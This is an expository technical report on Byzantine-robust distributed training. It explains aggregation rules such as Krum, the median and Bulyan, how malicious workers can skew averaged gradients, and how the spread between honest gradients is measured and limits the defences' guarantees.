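# The variance between worker gradients in distributed training, and what it gives attackers and defenders

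## Distributed training with workers that cannot all be trusted

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Some projects do it because one computer would take far too long, others because the training data is stored on devices whose owners will not share it. Usually, a central server keeps the model, the other computers, called workers, calculate how it should change, and the server combines their answers into one update. Research on Byzantine-robust learning studies the case where some of those answers are false and the server does not know which.

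### One training step

A model can be treated as a long list of numbers, called its parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of training examples. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss has an entry giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient would require a pass over the whole dataset, so the computer estimates it by averaging the gradient over a small random sample of examples, called a mini-batch. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this estimate and update many thousands of times.

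Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the distributed form of SGD as a series of synchronous rounds:

1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ to all n workers.
2. Each worker i draws a mini-batch from its share of the data, computes a gradient gᵢ and sends it back.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n gradients into one vector.
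4. The server updates the model: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · F(g₁, …, gₙ), where the learning rate η is a small positive number.

If a gradient fails to arrive, the server puts a vector of zeros in its place.

F is usually the plain average, which offers no protection. Suppose a model has one parameter and three workers, and the two honest workers send 2 and 4. If an attacker controls the third worker and wants the server to use −100, the attacker sends −306, because (2 + 4 − 306)/3 = −100. For any other target u, the attacker sends 3u − 6. The same arithmetic works entry by entry on a gradient with billions of entries.

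Changing the weights in the average does not protect it from a malicious worker. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single worker can make any weighted sum of the gradients gᵢ, with nonzero weights λᵢ, equal any vector U. If worker n is the attacker, it sends (U − Σλᵢgᵢ)/λₙ, where the sum runs over the other n − 1 workers. The attacker must know the other gradients to produce U exactly. Without that knowledge, it can still wreck the model by sending a very large vector, but it has less control over where the model's parameters end up.

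### Byzantine workers and what they may know

A Byzantine worker may send anything, while an honest worker follows the protocol. The term "Byzantine" comes from older work on fault-tolerant computing, and it covers accidents, such as software bugs, corrupted data and machines that have fallen behind, as well as malice, such as an intruder. By convention, n is the total number of workers and f is the number that are Byzantine.

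Most of the theory assumes that these f workers collude as if one attacker controlled them all, know the aggregation rule, and see the honest gradients of the current step before choosing their own. Because the workers see those gradients, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, call the adversary omniscient. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume a stronger attacker that knows every training example in the system and the server's random bits, and may take over a different set of workers in each round. The attacker cannot tamper with the server or overwrite the parameters, and can influence training only through the f vectors it submits at each step.

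Theorists also require f < n/2. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) notes that no algorithm can give a general guarantee if at least half the workers are Byzantine. When two equally large groups send conflicting gradients, the server has no basis for choosing between them.

Assuming such a strong attacker is useful because a guarantee against it also holds against every weaker one. Real attackers are usually weaker, and in particular they know less. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) assumes that malicious participants share information and see the current model but have no access to other participants' private data, so they have to estimate the honest gradients, for instance from their own data.

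Attackers are often fewer, too. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that leading attack papers let the adversary control up to 25% of participants. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. At more plausible shares, the plain average was more robust than the three-number example suggests. When 0.1% of participants trained on deliberately wrong labels, accuracy on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. Shejwalkar and colleagues take such results as evidence that averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems generous, because accuracy in the same tests fell ten percentage points, to 73.4%, when only 0.01% of participants sent purpose-built false updates.

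Many aggregation rules need f as an input. Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows f, which favours the defender. They argue that an operator can estimate it from past failures. This is reasonable for hardware faults, but past failures are a poor guide to an attacker who has not struck yet, so in practice the operator has to guess f and may guess too low.

### Five robust aggregation rules

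A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average and should stay near the average of the honest workers' gradients, whatever f of the inputs contain. Resisting false gradients is not enough, because a server that always outputs zero is immune to them but learns nothing, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) remark in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

Five rules recur in the literature, and a small example helps distinguish them. Suppose seven workers send these values for a single parameter: 1.0, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.7 and 50. The worker that sent 50 is Byzantine, and its value is false. The honest values average 1.9, while all seven average about 8.8.

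The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values for each parameter, which is 2.0 in the example. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction β of the values at each end for each parameter, then averages the rest. It has to discard at least f values at each end to be safe against f Byzantine workers. Discarding one value from each end in the example gives 2.08.

The geometric median treats each gradient as a single point in space. It is the point v that minimises the sum of distances

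‖v − g₁‖ + ‖v − g₂‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. With one parameter this is just the median, so the example gives 2.0 again. Chen and colleagues observe that if one squares the distances, the minimising point becomes the plain average. Leaving them unsquared is what keeps one very distant point from dragging the result along with it.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks out one of the gradients that the workers sent. Each gradient gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

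s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 gradients gⱼ closest to gᵢ.

The gradient with the lowest score becomes the update. Krum requires n > 2f + 2. In the example, each value's score counts four neighbours; 2.0 has the lowest score, 0.70, and the false 50 scores above 9,000. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring gradients.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan, which adds a second filter after Krum. Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 gradients. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f − 2 selected values closest to the median of all the selected values. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine. The 2018 paper uses these constants, but other descriptions, such as the one in *FedGraM* (2025), use n − 2f and n − 4f. In the example, Bulyan selects three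 values, keeps one and returns 2.0.

Krum would fail without its restriction to near neighbours. Two Byzantine workers are enough to defeat a simpler rule that picks the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One worker sends a vector so remote that it pulls the mean of all the vectors far from the honest gradients, and the other sends a vector at that displaced mean. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks the second false vector.

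Krum closes this gap by ignoring remote vectors. It can still pick a false gradient, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that the harm then has a ceiling:

- A false gradient can win only if its score is no higher than the score of any honest gradient.
- Each honest gradient leaves f + 1 others outside its circle of neighbours. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest.
- That honest outsider lies at least as far away as any neighbour. Every neighbour, Byzantine or not, is therefore no farther off than some other honest gradient, and this caps the honest scores.
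- The winning false gradient has at least n − 2f − 2 honest gradients among its own neighbours, so a low score places it near honest ones.

The upper bound on Krum's error thus consists entirely of distances between honest gradients. The median has a simpler version of this property. As long as f < n/2, it lies between the smallest and largest honest values.

All five rules assume that honest gradients lie close together and that false ones lie far from them. A false gradient far from the rest has little or no effect. One that lies among the honest gradients may get through, and the damage it can do is small only if the honest gradients are close to one another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that Krum, the median and Bulyan require honest gradients to be "sufficiently clumped", but they found that this was rarely true in their experiments.

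### Who holds the data

How closely honest gradients agree depends largely on how the workers got their examples. When a single operator owns the whole dataset, shuffles it and divides it among the workers, they all draw from effectively the same distribution, and their gradients differ only because of random sampling. Shuffled data is close to the textbook ideal of independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, which Blanchard and colleagues assume in their proof.

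Such an operator may still have reason to distrust the workers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give public clouds and volunteer computing as examples where the server has all the training data. Owning the data also allows defences beyond the five rules, since the server can give the same examples to several workers and compare their results. A company that spreads one training run over its own datacentres has less reason for distrust, because its Byzantine workers are mostly broken machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes that case from training over the internet by many independent parties. Malice is mainly a concern in the internet case.

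In federated learning, clients such as phones, hospitals or firms each train on their own data and send only the result to the server. A client often takes many SGD steps before it reports, and then sends its update, the total change in the parameters, instead of a single gradient. The same aggregation rules apply to updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues divide the field by scale. Cross-device systems have thousands to billions of clients, such as the phones behind Gboard. Cross-silo systems have up to about a hundred, typically institutions such as banks and hospitals that have signed a contract and have professionals to maintain their software. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates an unlikely threat in cross-silo systems. They also reported that, as of 2021, the plain average was the only aggregation rule that federated applications used in practice.

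The i.i.d. assumption is a poor fit for federated learning. Tripathi and colleagues mention that a phone's data reflects the apps its owner uses, and that a hospital's scans reflect the patients of its region. Honest clients can therefore send updates that point in different directions. The server, which is not allowed to see the data, has trouble telling an honest hospital with unusual patients from a malicious one.

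### Where untrusted workers train models today

According to Tripathi and colleagues, keyboard prediction on phones and medical imaging across hospitals remain the standard federated applications. Open networks now also train language models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run open to anyone with enough hardware, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Two earlier internet runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, had admitted only approved participants. *ImportAI 449* (Import AI, 2026) puts the number of participants in the Covenant-72B run at about 20, each with eight high-end GPUs, and calls the model a bit old-fashioned for 2026. A single dishonest participant would therefore be about 5% of the total, far more than the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues thought realistic for phones.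 The network does not rely on any of the five rules. A validator tests a sample of the updates on small batches of data to see whether they lower the loss, and marks down participants whose updates help less on their assigned data than on other data. The system then scales the selected updates relative to their median length, so that no single one can dominate, and averages them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes another open run, in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Its main safeguard against malicious participants is a program that verifies the software package of each machine that asks to join. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a third open network, which relies on payment, and warns that without effective incentives malicious participants can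 disrupt training.

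## How the spread between honest gradients is defined and measured

The spread measures how closely honest gradients agree, which all five rules depend on. It is the mean squared distance of the honest workers' gradients from their average at one training step. If H honest workers send the gradients g₁, …, g_H, and ḡ is the average of these vectors, then

spread = (1/H) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖².

A server in a live system cannot calculate the spread, because it does not know which workers are honest. Researchers calculate it in simulations, where they decide which workers are Byzantine, or in runs with no Byzantine workers.

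### Offset and noise

An equation separates the effect of unequal data from the effect of random batches:

gᵢ = m + aᵢ + eᵢ.

Here m is the average of the full local gradients that honest workers would compute from all their data. The offset aᵢ is the difference between worker i's full local gradient and m. It doesn't depend on which batch the worker draws, but it changes with the model's parameters. The noise eᵢ comes from the choice of batch, has mean zero, and is independent across workers. Worker i's noise variance, vᵢ, is the expected value of ‖eᵢ‖², and v is the average of vᵢ over the honest workers.

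The expected spread follows in four steps:

1. The offsets sum to zero, so ḡ = m + ē, where ē is the average of the noise vectors.
2. Worker i's deviation from the average is therefore gᵢ − ḡ = aᵢ + (eᵢ − ē).
3. Its squared length is ‖aᵢ‖² + ‖eᵢ − ē‖² plus the cross term 2aᵢ · (eᵢ − ē). The expected value of the cross term is zero, because aᵢ is fixed while the noise averages out.
4. The mean of ‖eᵢ − ē‖² over the workers equals the mean of ‖eᵢ‖² minus ‖ē‖². The expected values of these quantities are v and v/H, since averaging H independent noise vectors divides their variance by H.

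Putting the pieces together gives

expected spread = (1/H) · Σ ‖aᵢ‖² + (1 − 1/H) · v.

The sum over the offsets is the heterogeneity, and the remaining term is sampling noise. The factor 1 − 1/H appears because ḡ contains a share of every worker's noise, so it lies slightly closer to the gradients than m does. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) instead measures the spread from m for one client picked at random, so its bound is the full noise variance plus the heterogeneity.

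Suppose four honest workers train a model with one parameter. Their full local gradients are 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the gradients of single examples vary around these values with variance 4. The average m is 2 and the offsets are −1, −1, 1 and 1, which gives a heterogeneity of 1. A batch of b examples has noise variance 4/b, so the expected spread is 1 + (3/4)(4/b), or 1 + 3/b.

| Batch size | Sampling noise | Heterogeneity | Expected spread |
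|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 1,600 | 0.002 | 1 | 1.00 |

Increasing the batch size from 1 to 16 removes 70% of the spread. Increasing it another hundredfold removes only 16% of the remainder, because the spread cannot fall below 1. If all four workers had a full gradient of 2, the spread would shrink towards zero as batches grew. Karimireddy and colleagues write that larger batches do not make gradients any more similar when workers hold, for example, different classes of data, though strictly this is true only once heterogeneity dominates, as it does here by a batch size of 16.

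The 1/b rule holds only when examples are drawn independently, as McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) point out in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. If a worker samples without replacement from D examples, the noise variance scales with 1/b − 1/D. For a phone that holds 20 examples and uses batches of 16, the noise variance is therefore a fifth of what the 1/b rule predicts.

The boundary between noise and heterogeneity depends on what counts as a worker's data. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives each worker a fixed dataset. If an operator shuffles a large dataset and gives 100 examples to each worker, the workers' full gradients differ a little by chance, and this counts as heterogeneity because larger batches can't remove it. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues,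 2026) assumes that workers draw fresh examples in every round, so the same chance difference counts as sampling noise. The choice matters little when local datasets are large, but it can matter when they are small, as they may be on phones.

### Separating the two parts

A single measurement of the spread mixes noise and heterogeneity. Two independent batches per worker are enough to separate them:

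1. With the model's parameters held fixed, each worker draws two independent batches of the same size and computes the gradients gᵢ and gᵢ′.
2. Both gradients contain the same m and the same aᵢ, so gᵢ − gᵢ′ = eᵢ − eᵢ′. The expected squared length of this difference is 2vᵢ, and half of it is an estimate of worker i's noise variance.
3. Averaging these estimates over the workers gives an estimate of v.
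4. Subtracting (1 − 1/H) times that estimate from the spread of g₁, …, g_H leaves an estimate of the heterogeneity.

Suppose the four workers use batches of 16 and compute gradients of 1.4, 0.6, 3.5 and 2.6 on their first batches and 0.7, 1.2, 2.9 and 3.4 on their second. Squaring the difference between each worker's two gradients, halving the result and averaging over the workers gives 0.23, close to the true noise variance of 0.25. The spread of the first four gradients is 1.23. Subtracting three quarters of 0.23 from it gives an estimated heterogeneity of 1.06, compared with a true value of 1.

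The method doubles the work on the steps where researchers use it, and it is unreliable when noise makes up most of the spread. With batches of one example, three quarters of the expected spread is noise, and subtracting one uncertain estimate from another can give a negative estimate of heterogeneity. Using larger batches or averaging repeated measurements at the same parameters makes the result more reliable.

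A worker can also estimate its noise from a single batch. In *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026), each client computes a separate gradient for every example and averages their squared distances from the batch mean. This estimates the variance of one example's gradient, and dividing by the batch size gives the variance of the batch's average gradient. However, training software normally produces only that average. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention in *OpenGNS* that one method of measuring individual gradients needs custom GPU code.

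When one operator runs all the machines, the usual estimate costs almost nothing. McCandlish and his co-authors start from the fact that the expected squared length of a batch gradient is ‖m‖² + s/b, where s is the per-example variance, the total noise variance of a single example's gradient. Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns:

s ≈ (‖g_small‖² − ‖g_big‖²) / (1/b_small − 1/b_big)

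‖m‖² ≈ (b_big ‖g_big‖² − b_small ‖g_small‖²) / (b_big − b_small).

The server can use each worker's gradient as the small-batch measurement and the average over all workers as the big-batch one, so it only has to record their lengths.

This shortcut treats every difference between workers as noise, which is correct only for i.i.d. data. For the four workers above, the true per-example variance is 4, but the expected estimate is 4 + 4b/3, which is about 5.3 for single examples, 25 for batches of 16 and more than 2,100 for batches of 1,600. An estimate of s that grows with the batch size is therefore a sign of heterogeneity. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) also estimates the variance from differences between workers' gradients, but it splits one common batch among the workers, so treating those differences as noise is reasonable.

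Even with i.i.d. data, these estimates are noisy. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) compares gradients from batches of 1 and 64 and averages over 4,096 batches to reduce the noise. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) reports that, for the same number of examples, shrinking the small batch always lowers the standard error, while the size of the big batch has no effect. An estimate from workers' gradients is therefore less precise when each worker has a large batch. To estimate the ratio s/‖m‖², researchers also have to average s and ‖m‖² separately before dividing, because a ratio of two noisy estimates tends to be too high.

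### The measures in use

Papers on attacks and defences rarely report the spread in the same form. The table lists the common measures, with values for the four workers at a batch size of 16.

| Measure | Definition | Four workers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation per coordinate | Square root of the variance between workers in one coordinate | about 1.09 |
| Total variance | Sum of those variances over all coordinates | 1.19 |
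| Variance-norm ratio | Spread divided by ‖m‖² | 0.30 |
| Pairwise distance | Mean of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over pairs of workers | 3.17 |
| Cosine similarity | gᵢ · gⱼ divided by ‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖ | 1 for full gradients |
| Gradient noise scale | Per-example variance s divided by ‖m‖² | 1 example |
| G-dissimilarity | Heterogeneity is at most G² at all parameter values | G is at least 1 |
| (G,B)-dissimilarity | Heterogeneity is at most G² + B²‖m‖² at all parameter values | G = 0 and B = 1/2 fit at this point |

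The standard deviation per coordinate suits rules that treat each parameter separately, such as the median and the trimmed mean. Total variance equals the spread for the same H gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define variance around the expected gradient instead of the workers' average, which removes the factor 1 − 1/H. With 50 workers, this changes the noise term by 2%.

Small deviations in each coordinate add up in a large model. If each of a billion coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.00001, the total variance is 0.1 and a typical gradient lies about 0.32 from the average. An attacker can therefore move the gradient a noticeable distance without standing out in any single coordinate.

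The variance-norm ratio compares the spread with the length of the gradient that the server wants to recover. A typical distance of 1 hardly matters if that gradient has length 100, but an error of that size can reverse the update if the length is 0.1. Convergence guarantees therefore use the ratio. For example, the guarantee that El-Mhamdi and colleagues give for the coordinate-wise median requires the ratio to be below 1/(n − f).

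Spread can also be measured by the distances between pairs of gradients, without computing the average gradient. Krum computes its scores from these distances. For i.i.d. workers, the expected squared distance between two gradients is 2v. Averaged over all pairs, the expected squared distance is 2H/(H − 1) times the spread, whether or not the data are i.i.d. Karimireddy and colleagues use a stricter measure, a bound ρ² on the expected squared distance between any two honest workers. In the four-worker example, the mean over all pairs is 3.17, but ρ² must be at least 4.5 to cover the distance between a worker at 1 and a worker at 3.

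Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Full gradients of 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 1, so this measure does not detect the heterogeneity in the example. Noise does affect it. If i.i.d. workers have a variance-norm ratio of r and the noise is spread over many coordinates, the cosine similarity between two honest gradients is about 1/(1 + r). This is 0.5 for a ratio of 1 and 0.01 for a ratio of 99, so two honest gradients can be almost perpendicular.

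The gradient noise scale is a property of single examples, so in principle it does not depend on the batch size. Dividing it by a worker's batch size gives the variance-norm ratio for i.i.d. data, apart from the factor 1 − 1/H. For example, a noise scale of 2,000 examples and a batch size of 50 give a ratio of about 40. McCandlish and colleagues proposed the noise scale to predict the largest useful batch size, and also derived a version that weights each direction by the curvature of the loss. The weighted version may predict useful batch sizes better, but it does not measure the distance between gradients.

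### Bounds that must hold everywhere

G-dissimilarity and (G,B)-dissimilarity differ from the other measures because they are assumptions about every possible setting of the parameters. A theorem needs such an assumption, since nobody knows in advance which parameters the training run will pass through. G-dissimilarity requires one constant G² to cap the heterogeneity everywhere:

(1/H) · Σ ‖aᵢ‖² ≤ G².

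Allouah, Guerraoui and their co-authors show that this fails even for linear regression with one parameter θ. The model predicts θx₁ for an input x₁, and the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the target x₂. Worker 1 holds one example with input 1 and target 0, and worker 2 holds one example with input 0 and target 1. Worker 1's gradient is θ. Worker 2's gradient is 0, because its prediction is 0 for every θ.

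The average gradient is θ/2, and each worker lies θ/2 away from it, so the spread is θ²/4. This grows without limit as θ grows, so no constant G² can bound it. The example has no sampling noise and no Byzantine workers.

(G,B)-dissimilarity lets the bound grow with the average gradient:

(1/H) · Σ ‖aᵢ‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖m‖².

In the two-worker case ‖m‖² is also θ²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 fit exactly for every θ. G² describes disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and must be at least the heterogeneity at the best parameters for the honest workers as a group. B² describes disagreement that grows with the average gradient. It also matters to defenders because the breakdown point, the share of Byzantine workers at which no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error, falls as B grows.

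For convex losses that meet some further conditions, Allouah and colleagues give a formula for a valid pair in which B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any local loss and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. In the two-worker case, L = 1 and μ = 1/2, so the formula gives B² = 3, which is valid but larger than the exact value of 1.

*Client Selection in Federated Learning with Data Heterogeneity and Network Latencies* (2025) uses a similar bound for each pair of clients and explains its parts for linear regression. The part that grows with the gradient comes from differences in the clients' inputs, while the constant part comes mainly from differences in their best parameters. The two-worker example fits this explanation because the workers have different inputs but θ = 0 is a best parameter for both. The paper also warns that the difference between two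 gradients is easy to measure but combines both parts. A single measurement with four workers has the same problem. Heterogeneity of 1 and ‖m‖² = 4 are consistent with G = 1 and B = 0, with G = 0 and B = 1/2, and with many pairs in between.

To estimate G and B, researchers need measurements at many parameter values. Allouah and colleagues call the exact values difficult to compute and use a heuristic:

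1. They train without Byzantine workers to find good parameters.
2. They choose a remote starting point, with every parameter equal to 10,000, and place 101 points on the straight line between it and the good parameters.
3. They compute the heterogeneity and ‖m‖² at each point.
4. For each of 100 candidate values of B², they find the smallest G² that satisfies the inequality at all 101 points. They keep the pair that gives the lowest theoretical error.

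The result depends on choices unrelated to the data. The line covers a tiny part of the parameter space, so the true constants may be larger. The theoretical error in the last step contains f, so the chosen pair can change with the number of Byzantine workers. If one fits only a constant G², its size can just reflect how far away the starting point is. In the two-worker problem, θ = 10,000 would give G² = 25 million.

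Toso and colleagues derive the constants instead of assuming them, for linear regression in which every worker's inputs have the same covariance. They apply the inequality to mini-batch gradients, so the spread has three parts: differences between the workers' true parameters, noise in the targets, and a part that grows with the average gradient. The last part corresponds to B² and shrinks in proportion to 1/b.

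Larger batches reduce B in the setting of Toso and colleagues, but not in the two-worker example, where B stays at 1 even though both workers use all their data. When all workers have the same input covariance, as in the first setting, their full gradients differ by a constant that does not depend on θ. Only sampling noise can then make the spread grow with the gradient, and larger batches reduce that noise. In the two-worker example, the workers' inputs differ in a way that makes the spread grow with the gradient even without sampling noise.

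### Why published figures are hard to compare

Total variance grows with model size because it is a sum over all the parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A model with a billion parameters and the same standard deviation per coordinate would have more than 12,000 times the total variance. The variance-norm ratio is less affected, because ‖m‖² is a sum over the same coordinates. Karimireddy and colleagues proved an error bound for the coordinate-wise median, used with their bucketing step, that also grows with the number of parameters. They suspect that this dependence comes from measuring noise by Euclidean length instead of coordinate by coordinate, since the median often beat Krum in their experiments.

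Many training programs clip gradients, shortening any that are longer than a set limit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used a limit of 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Clipping each worker's gradient at these limits keeps the spread from exceeding 4 for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-10. Clipping can also change the variance-norm ratio. For example, clipping the full gradients 1, 1, 3 and 3 at 2 turns them into 1, 1, 2 and 2, which lowers the spread from 1 to 0.25 and the ratio from 0.25 to 0.11. If all gradients have the same length and exceed the limit, clipping lowers the spread but doesn't change the ratio.

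Momentum is a running sum of past gradients in which older ones count for less. Workers may send this sum instead of their latest gradient, and the reported spread is then the spread of the sums. If each step multiplies the old sum by 0.9 and the noise stays constant, the noise variance eventually becomes 5.3 times that of a single gradient. With a factor of 0.99, it becomes about 50 times as large. The ratio of noise to signal may still fall, because the signal in the sum can grow faster than the noise. Some programs multiply the sum by one minus the factor to turn it into an average. With a factor of 0.9, this would cut the variance to about a nineteenth of a single gradient's without changing the ratio. A figure for the variance alone is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which form of momentum it used.

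As a model approaches a minimum, the average gradient shrinks, so the variance-norm ratio rises even if the spread stays the same. McCandlish and colleagues found in 2018 that the noise scale tends to increase significantly during training. Aach and colleagues saw the same increase in November 2026 in a dataset of more than 400 training runs, which covered image classifiers, language models and image generators of up to a billion parameters. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss, so comparing noise scales at equal loss is more informative than comparing them after an equal number of steps.

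The learning rate complicates even that comparison. In a language model that Aach and colleagues trained, the measured noise scale varied by nearly a factor of ten when they raised the learning rate 8-fold and 16-fold. They explain that a learning rate too small for the batch size inflates the measurement. El-Mhamdi and colleagues saw the opposite in their attacked runs, where a smaller learning rate lowered the variance-norm ratio until the model converged. One likely reason is that a slower run has made less progress after the same number of steps, so its average gradient is still large. Momentum at the workers may add to the effect.

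The ratio also changes when an attack succeeds, because the honest workers then compute gradients for a damaged model. In some runs by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the attack made the model's output stop depending on its input, and the variance-norm ratio fell to low values. They call this fall a distinctive sign of a very successful attack. With a successful defence, the ratio should rise, since the average honest gradient approaches zero. A low ratio in a run under attack is therefore not evidence that the defence worked unless the model's accuracy is also high.

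## How large the spread is when all workers draw from the same data

With i.i.d. data, worker gradients differ only through sampling noise and, when local datasets are small, chance differences between those datasets. This should be the easiest case for a defender, and the early guarantees for Krum and the median cover it. Those guarantees hold only if the variance-norm ratio stays below a limit, and researchers who checked this in small image classifiers found the ratio above the limit nearly every time.

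### What the early guarantees required

Each guarantee is only that the aggregation rule's expected output lies less than 90 degrees from the true gradient m, whatever the Byzantine workers send, so that a small step lowers the loss on average. To prove the angle is below 90 degrees, it is enough to show that the expected output lies within some distance R < ‖m‖ of m, because every point that close to m has a positive dot product with it. If R is larger than ‖m‖, the expected output could be zero or point backwards.

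For the coordinate-wise median, a value of R follows from the fact that the median never leaves the range of the honest values:

1. In each coordinate, the median's squared distance from m is at most the largest squared distance of any honest value.
2. The largest squared distance is at most the sum of the squared distances of all n − f honest values.
3. Adding up the coordinates and taking expected values gives R² = (n − f) · v, where v is the noise variance of one worker's gradient.
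4. R is therefore smaller than ‖m‖ if v/‖m‖² < 1/(n − f).

Krum's condition has the same form but a larger constant. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on momentum, require v/‖m‖² < 1/η(n,f)², where

η(n,f)² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the same constant. Blanchard and colleagues originally wrote the condition as η(n,f) · √d · σ < ‖m‖, where d is the number of parameters and σ is the standard deviation of one coordinate. The two forms are equivalent because d · σ² is the total variance v.

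With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the fraction in Krum's formula is 5,916/25, or about 237, and η² is about 551. The variance-norm ratio must therefore be below 1/551, so the true gradient must be more than 23 times as long as the standard deviation √v. The median's limit is 1/39, which requires a gradient more than 6 times as long as √v. The table gives both limits for other numbers of Byzantine workers.

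| Byzantine workers out of 51 | Krum: ratio below | Krum: ‖m‖/√v above | Median: ratio below | Median: ‖m‖/√v above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/104 | 10.2 | 1/50 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1/161 | 12.7 | 1/46 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 1/551 | 23.5 | 1/39 | 6.2 |
| 24 | 1/31,206 | 177 | 1/27 | 5.2 |

Krum's limit becomes very strict near f = 24, the most attackers it can handle with 51 workers, because the denominator n − 2f − 2 falls to 1. The median's limit loosens as attackers replace honest workers, but this is an artefact of step 2, where the bound has one term for each honest worker.

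*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) describes this kind of condition as sufficient, so a rule may still work when the condition fails. The median can probably tolerate ratios well above the proven limit. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and 12 of 51 workers are attackers who all send enormous values. The median is then the 26th smallest of the 39 honest values, only about 0.39 standard deviations above their mean. Even if the attackers do this in every coordinate, choosing the worse side each time, they can't turn the expected output against the true gradient unless the ratio exceeds about 6.5, roughly 250 times the proven limit. With 24 attackers, the median moves by about 1.56 standard deviations, and the ratio has to stay below about 0.4. A training run that breaks the condition loses its guarantee but may be far from failing, particularly when there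 are few attackers.

### What researchers measured

El-Mhamdi and colleagues checked the conditions in 400 training runs under attack. They trained their small MNIST network with 83 examples per gradient and a CIFAR-10 network with 50, using two published attacks and three defences: Krum, the median and Bulyan. In 394 of the 400 runs, Krum's condition never held. In the other six, neither condition held for more than 4 of 3,000 steps. The ratio was often 10 to 100 times too high.

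Training may have been going badly even at the few steps that met a condition, because a very successful attack can lower the ratio. The 400 runs come from the 2020 version of the paper. For the later conference version, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tested 736 configurations with six defences and ran each five times, or 3,680 runs in total. They still named the need for a low variance-norm ratio as the main weakness of current defences.

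Blanchard and colleagues had suggested that workers could meet Krum's condition, to a certain extent, by using mini-batches. Since the noise variance of independent examples falls in proportion to 1/b, a ratio that is 10 to 100 times too high calls for batches 10 to 100 times as large:

| Network | Examples per gradient | Needed if the ratio is 10 times too high | Needed if it is 100 times too high |
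|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83 | 830 | 8,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |

The lower figures are practical. At the upper end, 51 workers would process about 420,000 MNIST images at every step, six times as many as the dataset contains. If each worker instead used the entire training set, honest gradients would be identical and the server could use whichever gradient most workers sent, but distributing the work would then save no computation.

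El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, had already tried larger batches on an image classifier. They measured the ratio of the standard deviation to the gradient's length at several batch sizes up to 256, averaged it over the first 100 training steps, and compared it with the limits for two rules. The ratio stayed above Multi-Krum's limit at every batch size. They put this limit at 0.08 for 18 workers, five of them Byzantine. This report uses the square of their ratio, so the limit here is about 1/144, which agrees with the formula for Krum.

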